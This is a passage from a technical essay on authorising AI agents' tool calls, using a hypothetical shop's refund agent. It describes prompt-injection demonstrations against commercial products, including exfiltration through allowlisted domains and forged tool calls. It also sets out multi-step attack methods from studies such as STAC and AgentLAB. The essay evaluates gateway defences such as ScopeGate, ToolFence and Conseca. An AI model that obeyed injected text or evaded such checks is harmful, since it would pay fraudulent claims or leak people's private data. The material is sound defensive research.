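Willison acknowledged in *Prompt injection* in November 2025 that the trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose the shop built a smaller agent that received one complaint at a time and could only pay refunds. It would pass the trifecta test because it would hold no private data worth stealing, but it could still repeatedly pay false claims.

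Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or some other reliable means of validation.

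Willison liked the rule but objected to its diagram, which labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and state changes "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to one could change things only somewhere unimportant, such as a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the small refund agent has all three properties, because the shop's payment system matters. An auditor who took "sensitive systems" to mean only confidential ones would approve the agent.

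The rule also applies to one session at a time, while a customer's record lasts for years. If the shop ran a weekly batch of refunds from its own database, a bank account number there might have come from a stranger's email the week before, even though the session would seem to involve no untrustworthy input. An auditor who applies the rule therefore has to treat every field that outsiders can fill in as untrustworthy.

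Meta says that the rule isn't sufficient against excessive privileges, agent mistakes or lower-consequence results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. The shop's full agent needs all three properties to do its job, so under the rule it needs supervision. A more basic limitation for the shop is that the rule doesn't determine which calls to supervise. That depends on what kinds of harm the permitted calls can do. The rest of the audit can look for six kinds: a wrong value, wrong data sent to an allowed destination, false content, a harmful sequence, repetition and delegated instructions.

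### Wrong value

A permitted call can use the right tool, with arguments within the limits, and still contain a wrong value. Suppose a customer writes that his 180-euro coffee machine never arrived. The order record shows that the courier delivered it on Tuesday, and the machine is in his kitchen. The agent relies on the email instead of the record and refunds 180 euros. The gateway allows the refund because the customer is on file and the amount is below 200 euros. Comparing the refund with the order's price would not help, since they are equal. The gateway would also have to check the delivery status.

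The AgentDojo attack that books the most expensive hotel in Paris is of this kind. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a slower version on simulated agents, with no real purchases. In one example, the user tells a shopping agent to prefer cheaper products, and text planted in product descriptions and search results gradually shifts its preference to something else, such as a brand. Attacks that shift an agent's objective like this succeeded 73.7 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and 5.3 per cent against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both of which are about a year old.

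### Allowed destination, wrong data

A customer writes that a neighbour's parcel keeps coming to his door and asks where it should go. The agent looks up the neighbour's order and emails him her address. The gateway allows the email because he is a customer on file, and it doesn't check the text against anyone's records. If he is actually a former partner whom she moved away from, the shop has done her serious harm, even though it has lost no money.

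Security researchers have demonstrated this kind of leak many times on commercial products. In each case in the table, hostile text led an agent to send private data by a route that the product permitted. Willison describes all of these cases on his weblog. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting tools to agents.

| Product | What it permitted | What the researchers showed |
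|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server (2025) | reading public issues and private code, and proposing changes to code | an issue filed by a stranger could make the agent put private data into a proposed change |
| Salesforce Agentforce, "ForcedLeak" (September 2025) | loading images from listed domains | one listed domain had expired, so the researchers registered it and received data on sales leads |
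| Google Antigravity (November 2025) | browsing to listed domains | the default list included a public service on which an attacker can record incoming data |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | network traffic to listed domains, including Anthropic's own | the agent could upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork (May 2026) | emailing the user's own inbox without approval | opening such an email could send data to the attacker |

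All five are demonstrations, and none of the accounts describes a criminal using the flaw. The EchoLeak flaw of 2025 also belongs in this group. Willison says vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by.

Whoever writes an allowlist names a destination and assumes something about who receives data there. Anthropic's domain serves every Anthropic customer, including an attacker with an account. Salesforce's list still included a domain the company no longer owned. The shop's rule about customers on file likewise assumes that such a customer is honest and will receive only his own data, but the gateway checks neither.

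### False content

A staff member asks the agent to summarise the month's complaints for the managers. A rival of the shop's lamp supplier wrote several of the emails, posing as different customers and describing lamps that overheated and scorched a table. The agent writes in its report that the supplier's lamps are a fire risk. The gateway allows the agent to save the report because the file is in the right folder, and the managers cancel the supplier's contract.

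Security researchers call this a semantic attack because the harm lies in the meaning of permitted content. The software behaves normally, and the damage occurs when a person believes the report. Such an attack may not need a hostile instruction, since an accurate summary of deceptive emails is still misleading.

Blocking the routes by which data leaves does not prevent false content. OpenAI says, in a description Willison quotes, that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing network requests so that an injection cannot send data to an attacker, but that an injection in a web page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of a response.

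In one demonstration of harm through false content, OpenAI's attacking model got the Atlas agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent was presumably allowed to write to the chief executive, and the letter was harmful because of what it said. A real but mild incident happened in January 2024, when the delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service bot after customers found they could make it swear at them, according to a passage from The Economist that Willison reproduces. Replying to customers was the bot's job. The attackers were the bot's own users, and DPD was embarrassed and lost the use of the bot.

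### Harmful sequence

An attacker writes to the shop as customer C-2081 and says he has changed banks. The agent updates the account number in the record. A week later, the real C-2081 reports a broken lamp, and the agent correctly refunds 38 euros to the account on file, which now belongs to the attacker. Both requests are ordinary, and either call would be harmless without the other. The gateway allows both because it checks each call separately.

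*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for sequences like this. In one example, a user asks an agent to compress a patent application to save space, then delete the original as a duplicate, and finally clear out old compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

To build such a case, a language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last call reveals the harmful aim. Another model runs the chain in a simulated environment and repairs any call that fails. A third model then writes innocent-sounding requests that lead to every call except the last. The agent under test receives this invented conversation as its own history. An attacking model then has up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call, and a judging model decides whether the attack succeeded.

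Across 483 cases and eight models, the attacks succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time on average, and 93.4 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1. Magistral Small had the lowest rate, at 77.8 per cent, partly because it sometimes lacked the ability to carry out the request. Jiang and colleagues adapted the method for newer models and measured 94.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, 95.9 per cent for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 73.3 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They had selected harmful tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused when acting as a monitor, so a model can evidently detect that a task is harmful when given the whole task, yet still complete it in pieces.

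We can learn little from these rates about the danger from customers' emails, because the attacker in both studies is the user. In the shop, that would be a dishonest member of staff or someone who had taken over a staff account. Li and colleagues leave attacks through third-party text to future work. Jiang and colleagues tested such attacks, using planted text that led the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through plausible intermediate steps. The attacks succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1, 43.1 per cent against Gemini and zero per cent against Claude. A single blunt injection had succeeded against GPT-5.1 only about 2 per cent of the time, roughly a tenth as often as the gradual approach.

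The design of STAC probably raises its attack success rates in other ways. The agent never agreed to the early calls, which were part of an invented history. Li and colleagues justify this by arguing that someone who controls an account could forge such a history. GPT-4.1 both planned and judged the attacks, and the team leaves checks by human judges to later work. The attacker also knew everything about the simulated environment. When the team tried 32 tasks on real file and browser tools, with an attacker who saw only the tools' descriptions, success against GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5 per cent, still well above the 12.5 per cent for an attacker without a prepared chain.

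The build-up may also matter less than the method's name suggests. In the 390 cases used for the comparison, the full attack succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time, and a single request for the final step, with no history, succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time. Many of these final requests must have looked harmless on their own, as a request to clear out old compressed files does.

Every defence in the study added to the model's instructions. Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each call cut the attack success rate on the first turn from 87.4 to 58.6 per cent, but by the third turn it was back to 86.7 per cent. The most durable defence, which gave the model guidelines learned from earlier attacks, left it at 78.1 per cent. The study did not include a gateway that kept a record of earlier calls. In the shop, such a gateway could hold any refund that follows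 a change of bank account, however the model interpreted the conversation.

### Repetition

One false refund of 190 euros is a nuisance, but 300 of them cost the shop 57,000 euros, and each one passes the same check. They might come from 300 emails that reuse a story known to work, or from a single email that persuades the agent to compensate everyone who bought a certain lamp. An attacker can also split a large claim into small ones, because the gateway would deny a refund of 600 euros but allow four of 150.

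Permitted calls can also leak data. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had restricted the tool so that the model couldn't put private information into a web address it wrote itself. Paul found that the model could still follow links on a page it had already fetched. His site led the model through a series of permitted visits, each of which revealed a little, until he had the user's name, home city and employer. This was a demonstration, and Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

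A cap on a running total would catch many such cases, but few agents seem to have one. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on aggregate effects as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

### Delegated instructions

The shop receives a notice, apparently from the manufacturer, about a faulty batch of lamps. The notice includes a request to pay each of five customers 150 euros in compensation. A staff member tells the agent, "Do what this notice asks." An attacker wrote the notice and opened all five customer accounts. The agent makes five permitted refunds.

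The agent has done exactly what its user asked. Training a model to ignore commands in outside text doesn't help here, because the user has told it to follow them. The deceived person is the staff member, who might have made the same mistake without an agent. But someone paying the refunds by hand would see the five names and five amounts, and might question them.

People often delegate in this way when they ask an agent to follow installation instructions, a recipe or a form. The attack on Antigravity, which was a demonstration, began with a web page disguised as a guide to connecting two pieces of software, the sort of document a programmer gives an agent to follow. Willison raised a similar worry about Claude Code's Auto Mode in August 2026. He imagined a software package whose documentation includes an instruction to fetch a second, malicious package before running the tests. He wasn't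 sure how any version of Auto Mode could protect against that.

### What makes a call wrong in context

A refund of 180 euros is right if the parcel is lost and wrong if it has arrived, though the call is the same in both cases. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, take this as their starting point. They treat security as a relation between a call and its context. The context consists of the user's request, the calls and results so far, the agent's memory, the state of outside systems, the sources that have proved their identity, and a map of who may access what. A call is secure if it has four properties:

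- Task alignment: the user's task is allowed, and the agent's actions so far have kept to it.
- Action alignment: this particular call serves that task.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the call came from authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user.
- Data isolation: everyone who receives data through the call may have it.

The email with the neighbour's address clearly violates data isolation. The address comes from her record, which he has no permission to see, so the call is wrong whatever he said to obtain it. Siu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a cooking assistant mentions one user's grocery budget to another. They note that benchmarks typically reset the agent between tasks and so cannot detect leaks from one session to the next.

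Source authorisation is harder to pin down. If an agent may never follow an unauthenticated source, it can't follow a recipe from a website. The framework therefore makes an exception for calls that serve the user's task. Write *T* for task alignment, *A* for "the call serves the task", *S* for "every instruction came from an authenticated source", and *D* for data isolation. The combined definition is then

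*secure = T and A and (S or A) and D*

But whenever *A* is true, "*S* or *A*" is true as well, so the formula reduces to

*secure = T and A and D*

and the source of the instructions never affects the result. That conflicts with the claim by Siu and colleagues that each of the four properties is necessary. It also conflicts with one of their own examples, in which text on a recipe website makes the cooking assistant pay with a particular card. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, on the grounds that only the user should choose the card. Their formula would allow it.

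The shop's forged notice falls into the same gap. The staff member's task was to follow the notice, so the five refunds serve the task and the formula allows them. Without the exception, the definition would forbid the refunds, but it would also forbid following a genuine notice. The card example suggests one solution, which is to check which decisions the user has delegated. Someone who tells an agent to follow a recipe has let the website choose the oven temperature but not the payment method. Similarly, the shop could let a manufacturer's notice identify a faulty batch but require the names of affected customers to come from the shop's own orders.

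The definition misses harm from repeated calls for a different reason. The context includes the state of outside systems, but none of the tests in the formula uses it. The test of whether a refund serves the task uses only the task, the call and the session so far, so it cannot account for a total of 300 refunds spread across 300 sessions.

Siu and colleagues present the tests as ideal functions and accept that perfect versions may never exist. To decide whether the refund for the coffee machine serves the task "refund the customer if the complaint is fair", a check would have to determine whether the complaint is fair. The framework still gives an auditor a list of the information a check would need. The shop's gateway has the argument values and a record of who is on file, but it has no record of the user's request, whose words prompted the call, or where the text of an email came from.

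### Whether a better policy would solve the problem

A harmful call can be blamed on a badly written policy only if the shop could have written a rule that its gateway can check, that blocks the harmful calls, and that still lets the agent do its work. A sceptic could go further and blame bad policies for all six kinds, arguing that the shop let its agent pay refunds without looking at the order and should fix that before blaming the language model. A policy that allowed nothing would indeed prevent every harmful call, but it would also stop the agent from working.

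Such a rule often exists for wrong values, sequences and repetition. The gateway could compare each refund with the order's price and delivery status. It could hold refunds for a week after a change of bank account, or ask the customer to confirm the change from the old email address. It could also limit the total paid out per day. A shop that has done none of this has a bad policy, and most of its losses from these three causes would be its own fault. However, these rules can turn away honest customers. Couriers sometimes mark a parcel as delivered when it isn't, and a gateway that always relies on the delivery status would then refuse a valid refund.

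False content is different, because the gateway would have to check whether a statement is true. It could compare the number of refunds in a report with the payment records, which would catch some errors. But nothing in the shop's systems shows whether a lamp scorched a table. Stricter limits on the length, format or location of reports would not make the false sentence any less damaging.

A better policy also often fails to stop attacks that use delegated instructions, though a rule may stop a particular attack. If the gateway required an order behind every refund, the attacker's five accounts would get no refunds until they had bought something. The attacker could then write a notice with instructions to do something else that the policy permits, such as emailing every customer. A rule that compares calls with the user's request would allow this call, because the user did ask for it. The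 shop could forbid the agent to act on outside documents, but that is much of what the staff want it for.

To prevent the agent from sending the wrong data to an allowed destination, the shop needs a rule that an email to a customer may contain only that customer's data. The gateway can't reliably apply this rule from the call alone. It could search the text for other customers' addresses, but the model might describe a house instead of giving its number, or translate the street name. To enforce the rule, the shop's software would have to track which records the agent had read before it wrote the email.

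## Checking each call at a gateway

To decide whether to allow a call, a gateway needs something to compare it with. For refunds, the shop's gateway uses a list of customers and a limit of 200 euros. Many agents' software makes no such comparison and only checks that the requested tool exists and that its arguments have the right form.

### Exposure, form and authorisation

Software can ask three different questions about a call such as `issue_refund(customer="C-2081", amount=190)`:

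- Exposure: does this agent have a tool called `issue_refund`? A tool allowlist answers this before the conversation starts.
- Form: is the customer number a piece of text, and is the amount a number? A schema, which lists each tool's arguments and their types, answers this.
- Authorisation: may this agent pay this amount to this customer? Only a policy about values can answer this.

A thief's bank account number has the same form as anyone else's, so it passes schema validation. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a program becomes a confused deputy if it checks only whether a tool is exposed to the model and whether the call has the right form, because the model's output then determines both what happens and whether it is allowed.

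Authorising only some of a call's arguments may not be enough. *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), a bulletin from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, describes a flaw in a tool that agents use to make web requests. The operator could list the hosts allowed to receive a password or other credential, but the model could set another argument that affected the request's route, which weakened the list's protection.

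### What three frameworks do by default

Developers often build agents on a framework, which supplies a ready-made harness. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked for a check on a call's argument values after the model proposes the call and before it runs. The check had to follow fixed rules and fail closed, denying the call if anything goes wrong. All three frameworks restrict which tools are available, but none authorises argument values by default.

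LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually validates the form of the arguments, and then runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but the framework doesn't block a call based on what they return. Calls run without human approval unless developers add a step for it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the model gets an error message, and the framework records no security event.

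Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and the Stripe key it uses can be limited to certain operations. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model proposes.

To show that the gap has consequences, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call on a simulated merchant system, and the account changed. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

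The audit covers public source code at particular versions, so later releases may differ. Mellafe Zuvic didn't test any live service or examine the software on Stripe's own servers, which may add checks. He also doesn't claim to have found vulnerabilities in the formal sense, since these frameworks leave authorisation to the developer. That is partly unavoidable, because LangChain's maintainers can't know which accounts a merchant pays. But LangChain could block a payment tool from running until the developer has supplied a policy.

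### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic built the gateway ScopeGate to supply the missing check. It contains no language model. For each proposed call, it goes through these steps in order:

1. **Scope.** If the policy doesn't name the tool, deny the call.
2. **Authorisation.** For every argument that the policy restricts, look up the value in a set of verified values. If it isn't there, deny the call.
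3. **Money ceiling.** If the tool moves money, deny the call unless the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. **Idempotency.** An idempotency key identifies one intended operation, so that payment software can recognise a repeat and pay only once. If the policy requires a key and the harness hasn't supplied one, deny the call.
5. **Result.** Allow a call that has passed every step. If an error occurs at any point, deny it.

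Suppose the shop loads its own policy into ScopeGate and requires a key for refunds. A refund to a customer who isn't on file fails at step 2, and a 5,000-euro refund fails at step 3. The refunds for the honest 38-euro lamp claim and the false 190-euro claim both pass.

ScopeGate denies any tool that the policy leaves out, but step 2 checks only the arguments that the policy lists. A policy that names `update_customer` and restricts none of its arguments therefore lets the model write anything into a customer's record. The operator has to find every argument that could do harm, which the makers of the web-request tool had failed to do.

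### Why the policy must come from outside the model

An email can cause the model to propose a different bank account, but it can't add that account to the verified set if the model has no influence over the set. If the model could write or extend its own policy, the email that corrupted the call could corrupt the policy too. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation.

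The shop unknowingly breaks this rule because the agent can change the customer file that the gateway uses to approve email addresses. The shop could fix this by giving the gateway a separate copy of customers' details that only staff can edit, or a copy made before the conversation began. The second option protects only the current conversation, because later copies will include any changes the agent made during it.

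Mellafe Zuvic's rule also covers policies written in advance. AWS takes a different view in its commercial service, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. According to AWS, an administrator can describe a rule in plain English, and the service generates the formal version and checks it in two stages. It confirms that the rule refers to real tools and arguments, and it uses mathematical proof to find rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.

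A ceiling of 2,000 euros that should have been 200 would pass these checks, because a rule with the wrong number is still a sensible rule. But customers' emails aren't used in the translation, so an injection in one can't affect it. The main danger is a mistranslation, which a person who reads the finished rule can catch. Mellafe Zuvic's ban seems right where nobody reads the rule but too strict otherwise.

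### ScopeGate's test results

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed ways of getting an unauthorised call past ScopeGate, including changes of letter case, invisible characters, look-alike letters, arguments of the wrong type and strange amounts. ScopeGate blocked all of them. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from the adaptive attacker described earlier and allowed all ten legitimate calls tested.

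In tests of a simulated payment agent, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials after reading a plausible message about updated finance details. Latam-GPT did the same in all ten trials of a separate scenario. ScopeGate denied every attempt.

The fixed tests exposed one bug in an early version of ScopeGate. Computers use NaN ("not a number") for the result of undefined arithmetic, and checking whether NaN is greater than any number always returns false. A rule that denies amounts greater than 200 therefore lets NaN through. ScopeGate now uses the safe form of argument check, which states what is allowed. It requires the amount to be finite and within range, so it rejects NaN.

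These tests are small, and Mellafe Zuvic lists wider testing by outsiders as future work. Even if the ten legitimate calls were a random sample of a shop's work, seeing no refusals would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A rate means less for the bypass attempts, because ScopeGate returns the same result for the same call every time. Those tests amount to a search for bugs, and a bug they missed would work for every attacker who found it.

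The payment test also suited ScopeGate well because the merchant had only one legitimate account and the operator knew it in advance, so any other account was certainly wrong. A shop that refunds thousands of strangers can't be certain that an unfamiliar account is wrong.

### The six kinds of harmful call

The previous section's examples show what remains when the gateway works perfectly. Under the shop's policy, ScopeGate allows all of them.

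| Kind of harm | Example | Why ScopeGate allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | a 180-euro refund for a coffee machine that arrived | the customer is on file and the amount is below the ceiling |
| Wrong data to an allowed destination | an email that gives a neighbour's address | the recipient is on file, and the policy sets no limit on the text |
| False content | a report that a supplier's lamps cause fires | the folder is correct, and the policy sets no limit on the text |
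| Harmful sequence | a new bank account, then a refund | the policy restricts neither the account nor the order of calls |
| Repetition | 300 refunds of 190 euros | each refund has its own key and is below the ceiling |
| Delegated instructions | five 150-euro refunds from a forged notice | all five customers are on file |

A stricter policy could stop the harmful sequence at its first step by allowing only verified bank accounts. That works for the merchant in the payment test. But the shop's customers change banks, and a new account would not already be verified, so the shop would have to refuse every change or send it to a person.

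The idempotency key helps when a fault makes the agent submit the same refund twice, but it has no effect on 300 separate claims because a well-built harness gives each one a new key.

More careful programming can't fix the wrong value, because ScopeGate's decision depends only on the tool's name, the arguments, the presence of a key and the fixed policy. These are the same whether or not the coffee machine arrived.

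Reading the text of a call may not help either. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that searches every argument for 22 patterns, most of them signs of technical attacks such as database commands hidden in a form field. In the paper's test, it blocked all 48 attacks (unrelated to Mellafe Zuvic's 48) and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were ordinary database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in many attacks on databases. None of these patterns would match a false sentence about a lamp or a refund of 180 euros.

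### Where to put the gateway

Mellafe Zuvic describes three places to put the check: inside the agent's application, in a separate program on the same machine, or in a central gateway that many agents share. His tests put it inside the application. He argues that all three give the same protection as long as every call with side effects passes through the check and the model can't influence the policy.

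A check inside the application is the easiest to add. According to AWS, its open-source framework Strands Agents lets developers register a function that inspects a tool's arguments and can cancel the call before it runs. The AEGIS gateway makes this decision in a separate service, but relies on code inside the application to intercept the model's calls and forward them. Yuan and colleagues say AEGIS offers no defence against calls made outside the software they have modified. If another program on the shop's server can contact the payment system directly, its payments bypass any check in the agent's application.

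A central gateway keeps the policy separate from the agent's code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) presents this as a way for a security team to change the rules without modifying the agent. The gateway also lets one team apply the same rules to many agents.

A drawback of the separation is that the gateway can use only the information sent to it. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* warns against losing the user's identity before a call reaches the gateway, since every call then runs with the agent's permissions. The shop couldn't give a trainee a lower refund limit than a manager if the gateway received only the identity "the support agent".

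Delay is a weak reason not to check each call. Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call on a local installation, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

The shop can test whether every refund has to go through the gateway by disconnecting it and seeing whether the agent can still pay one. If it can, the agent has a way around the check, usually because its own process holds the payment key. In AWS's design, the gateway uses its own credentials to reach each tool, so an agent without credentials of its own can pay only through the gateway.

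### Tool calls that no model had made

Model-level defences only work on tool calls that come from a model. In August 2026, researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers. The software accepted data that looked like a model's tool call without checking that a model had produced it (The Hacker News, 2026). In several cases, the model never ran, so its training, instructions and content filters had no effect.

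An attacker needed a valid login to exploit the flaw in AWS's service, the ability to alter a session's recorded events for Google's software, and code already running inside the agent's sandbox for Vercel's. A stranger who could only email the shop would have had none of these. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) states that the harm was limited to the tools a customer had configured. The public notices don't address whether anyone exploited the flaws before they were fixed.

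All three vendors had released fixes by the time of the presentation:

- AWS's service rejects tool calls that a caller supplies.
- Google's software checks that a human approval matches the tool and arguments in the recorded request, and refuses tool calls in messages from users.
- Vercel's software requires a short-lived authorisation that works once, for one tool and one input that it has seen the model propose.

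Each fix makes the software establish where a call came from before running it.

A related behaviour remains in Strands. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns developers that an agent treats its message history as trusted input, and that they must treat any history from a source they don't control as untrusted. The researchers told The Hacker News that AWS considers this the customer's responsibility. A developer who hasn't read the warning could therefore build an application with the same weakness.

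The flaws give the shop a reason to put the check immediately before the tool, after every point where a call could enter. The ceiling would then apply to a forged refund of 5,000 euros just as it would to one requested by a deceived model. A forged refund of 190 euros would still pass, however well the model resists deception. The audit's assumption of a compromised model is therefore reasonable even for a model that almost never falls for an injection, because the attacker could obtain a call of his choice without deceiving the model.

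### Rules that use the session's history

AWS's service can use more information than ScopeGate. Its basic rules are written in Cedar, a policy language. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, close to the shop's policy, allows refunds only if the user is John and the amount is below 500 dollars. As in ScopeGate, the service denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a basic rule can use information such as who is calling, the tool's input values and the time of day. But a rule can't define new kinds of object, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, so the shop couldn't describe its orders to the policy engine for a rule to consult.

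A gateway can also check a call against what happened earlier in the same session. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that do this, written in an extension of Cedar called Dogwood. In one example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a lookup tool returned within the past hour. The model can't misreport the lookup result because the gateway recorded it directly.

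The shop could adapt this to require that `lookup_order` has returned the same customer and a price equal to the refund. The 190-euro claim for the lamp would fail, but the false claim for the coffee machine would pass. Also requiring the order to be undelivered would stop the false claim, but it would also refuse the honest customer whose lamp arrived broken. The shop would need separate rules for missing and damaged goods, and an argument in the call to indicate which one applies. If the model fills in that argument, a customer's story can influence it.

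Dogwood can also count calls, add up amounts, impose a waiting period and limit an approval to one use. AWS's example budget denies a transfer once the session's total for the past five minutes reaches 3,000. But the history covers only one session, and the session's identifier is chosen by the caller, who can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS says such a limit isn't a security control against a determined caller.

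If the harness opens a session for each email, every refund starts a new count, so the shop's attacker doesn't need to control the identifier. The gateway also can't enforce the rule proposed earlier, to hold refunds for a week after a change of bank account. AWS limits the time window to 24 hours, and the change and the refund would probably fall in different sessions. The shop would have to enforce that rule in its payment software.

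A company could build its own system around Dogwood, a language that AWS released as open source in August 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that the published interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, not for production. A production system would need trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, because a rule that depends on past events can fail if the record of them is wrong or incomplete.

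AWS's documentation describes what the service can do but gives no evidence of how many attacks it stops. In log-only mode, the service records whether a policy would have allowed each call, without enforcing the result. The shop would learn far more about wrongful refusals from a month of these logs on real traffic than from ScopeGate's ten legitimate calls.

### Rules that use the user's request

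Neither ScopeGate's fixed policy nor a rule about history takes account of what the user asked for. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, use the request itself to decide which values a call may contain. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate language model turns the request into a list of permissions. Each one names a tool, the kind of effect it may have, how many times the agent may use it, and where each argument's value must come from:

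- An attested value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A derived value must appear in a particular field of an earlier result from a particular tool.
- A free value can be anything, because the argument carries no authority.

Ordinary code then checks every call against the permissions. It allows a call only if

*the task has reached the right stage, and the tool and effect match, and every value comes from its required source, and at least one use remains*

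Outside text can supply a value for a derived argument, but it can't create a permission. The code reserves one use before it runs the call, so two identical calls can't both take the last remaining use. When the agent needs a tool that isn't on the list, another language model decides whether the request justifies adding it.

For the staff member's request about order 4417, ToolFence might permit one refund, with the customer and amount taken from the order's record. The 190-euro refund would then be blocked, because 190 doesn't appear in that record. But the language model that writes the permissions might reasonably take the amount from the customer's email instead, since the staff member asked the agent to judge the complaint. The code enforces whichever source the model chose, so the refund would then pass.

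On AgentDojo, attacks on agents using Qwen3-max succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time without a defence and never with ToolFence. When the agents weren't under attack, ToolFence reduced the share of tasks they completed only from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent. In 524 of the 609 attacks that Li and colleagues could classify, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task didn't, so allowing only the tools each task needed could have blocked them. The other 85 used tools that the task did need but with different values, as the false refund does, and ToolFence stopped those too.

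Li and colleagues also tested how much the checks on values contribute. On another test suite, with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time against the full system and 24.0 per cent of the time when the researchers removed those checks but kept the restrictions on tools and effects. Task completion under attack hardly changed. This is direct evidence that checking values adds a lot of protection beyond restricting tools, at least against these attacks.

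Removing the language model that adds missing permissions left the attack success rate about the same, but task completion under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent, which is lower than the 40.1 per cent with no defence. Without the model, the list of permissions was fixed and blocked too many steps that the tasks needed.

ToolFence was much less effective against AgentLAB's long attacks, which spread their text over several emails, calendar entries and search results. With Qwen3-max, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 76.3 to 29.4 per cent, and with Llama 3.3 70B the rate was still 38.3 per cent. Li and colleagues explain that such attacks can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the reviewing model approves a permission that is too broad. The attackers had prepared these texts against a different model and didn't revise them for ToolFence, so an adaptive attacker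 might do better.

On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time per case rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. The added delay matters little for the shop, where nobody expects an email to be answered within seconds.

Checking where a value came from can fail to stop an attack when the user's own request contains the attacker's value. In a test of 285 unauthorised proposals, the full set of checks allowed five, all from one banking task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. ToolFence correctly traced the account to the user. It would likewise trace the five names to the shop's staff member if she copied them from the forged notice into her request.

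## Writing a policy for each task

A fixed policy has to suit every request an agent might receive. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a general assistant with a tool called `send_money`. The assistant needs the tool when its user says "refund the person who sent me money last week". If the user had asked for an inbox summary, the same call would be theft. A fixed policy that allows payments would leave the user open to this theft, but forbidding them would block the refund.

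The shop has this problem on a smaller scale. Its gateway must allow refunds because staff sometimes ask for them, so the agent can also issue one while it summarises the month's complaints. A task-specific policy, enforced only while the agent carries out one request, could block `issue_refund` during the summary. ToolFence's list of permissions is one such policy. Writing a policy by hand for every request would take too long, so researchers have a language model do it.

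### Policies written from trusted text

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed this arrangement at Google in *Contextual Agent Security* and called it Conseca. As in ToolFence, a separate language model writes the policy before the agent reads any outside text, and ordinary code enforces it. Conseca gives this model only the request, the tools' documentation and anything else the developer has declared trustworthy, such as the date.

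For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and the reason, written in English so that a person can check it. For example, if Alice asks the agent to reply to her urgent work emails, the policy allows emails from Alice to work.com addresses with "urgent" in the subject and forbids deleting anything. The conditions are regular expressions (text patterns), which are easy to get wrong. A pattern that matches "@work.com" anywhere in an address also accepts `eve@work.com.example.net`. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a simpler language might avoid such problems.

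The researchers tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The researchers also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test used only one planted email and tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so it shows that the approach can work but doesn't reliably measure how well.

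The developer has to decide which data the policy writer may trust. If the policy writer can see a list of colleagues' addresses, it can restrict emails to those people, but an address can itself contain an instruction. The shop's customer file is a poor choice of trusted data because customers typed much of it.

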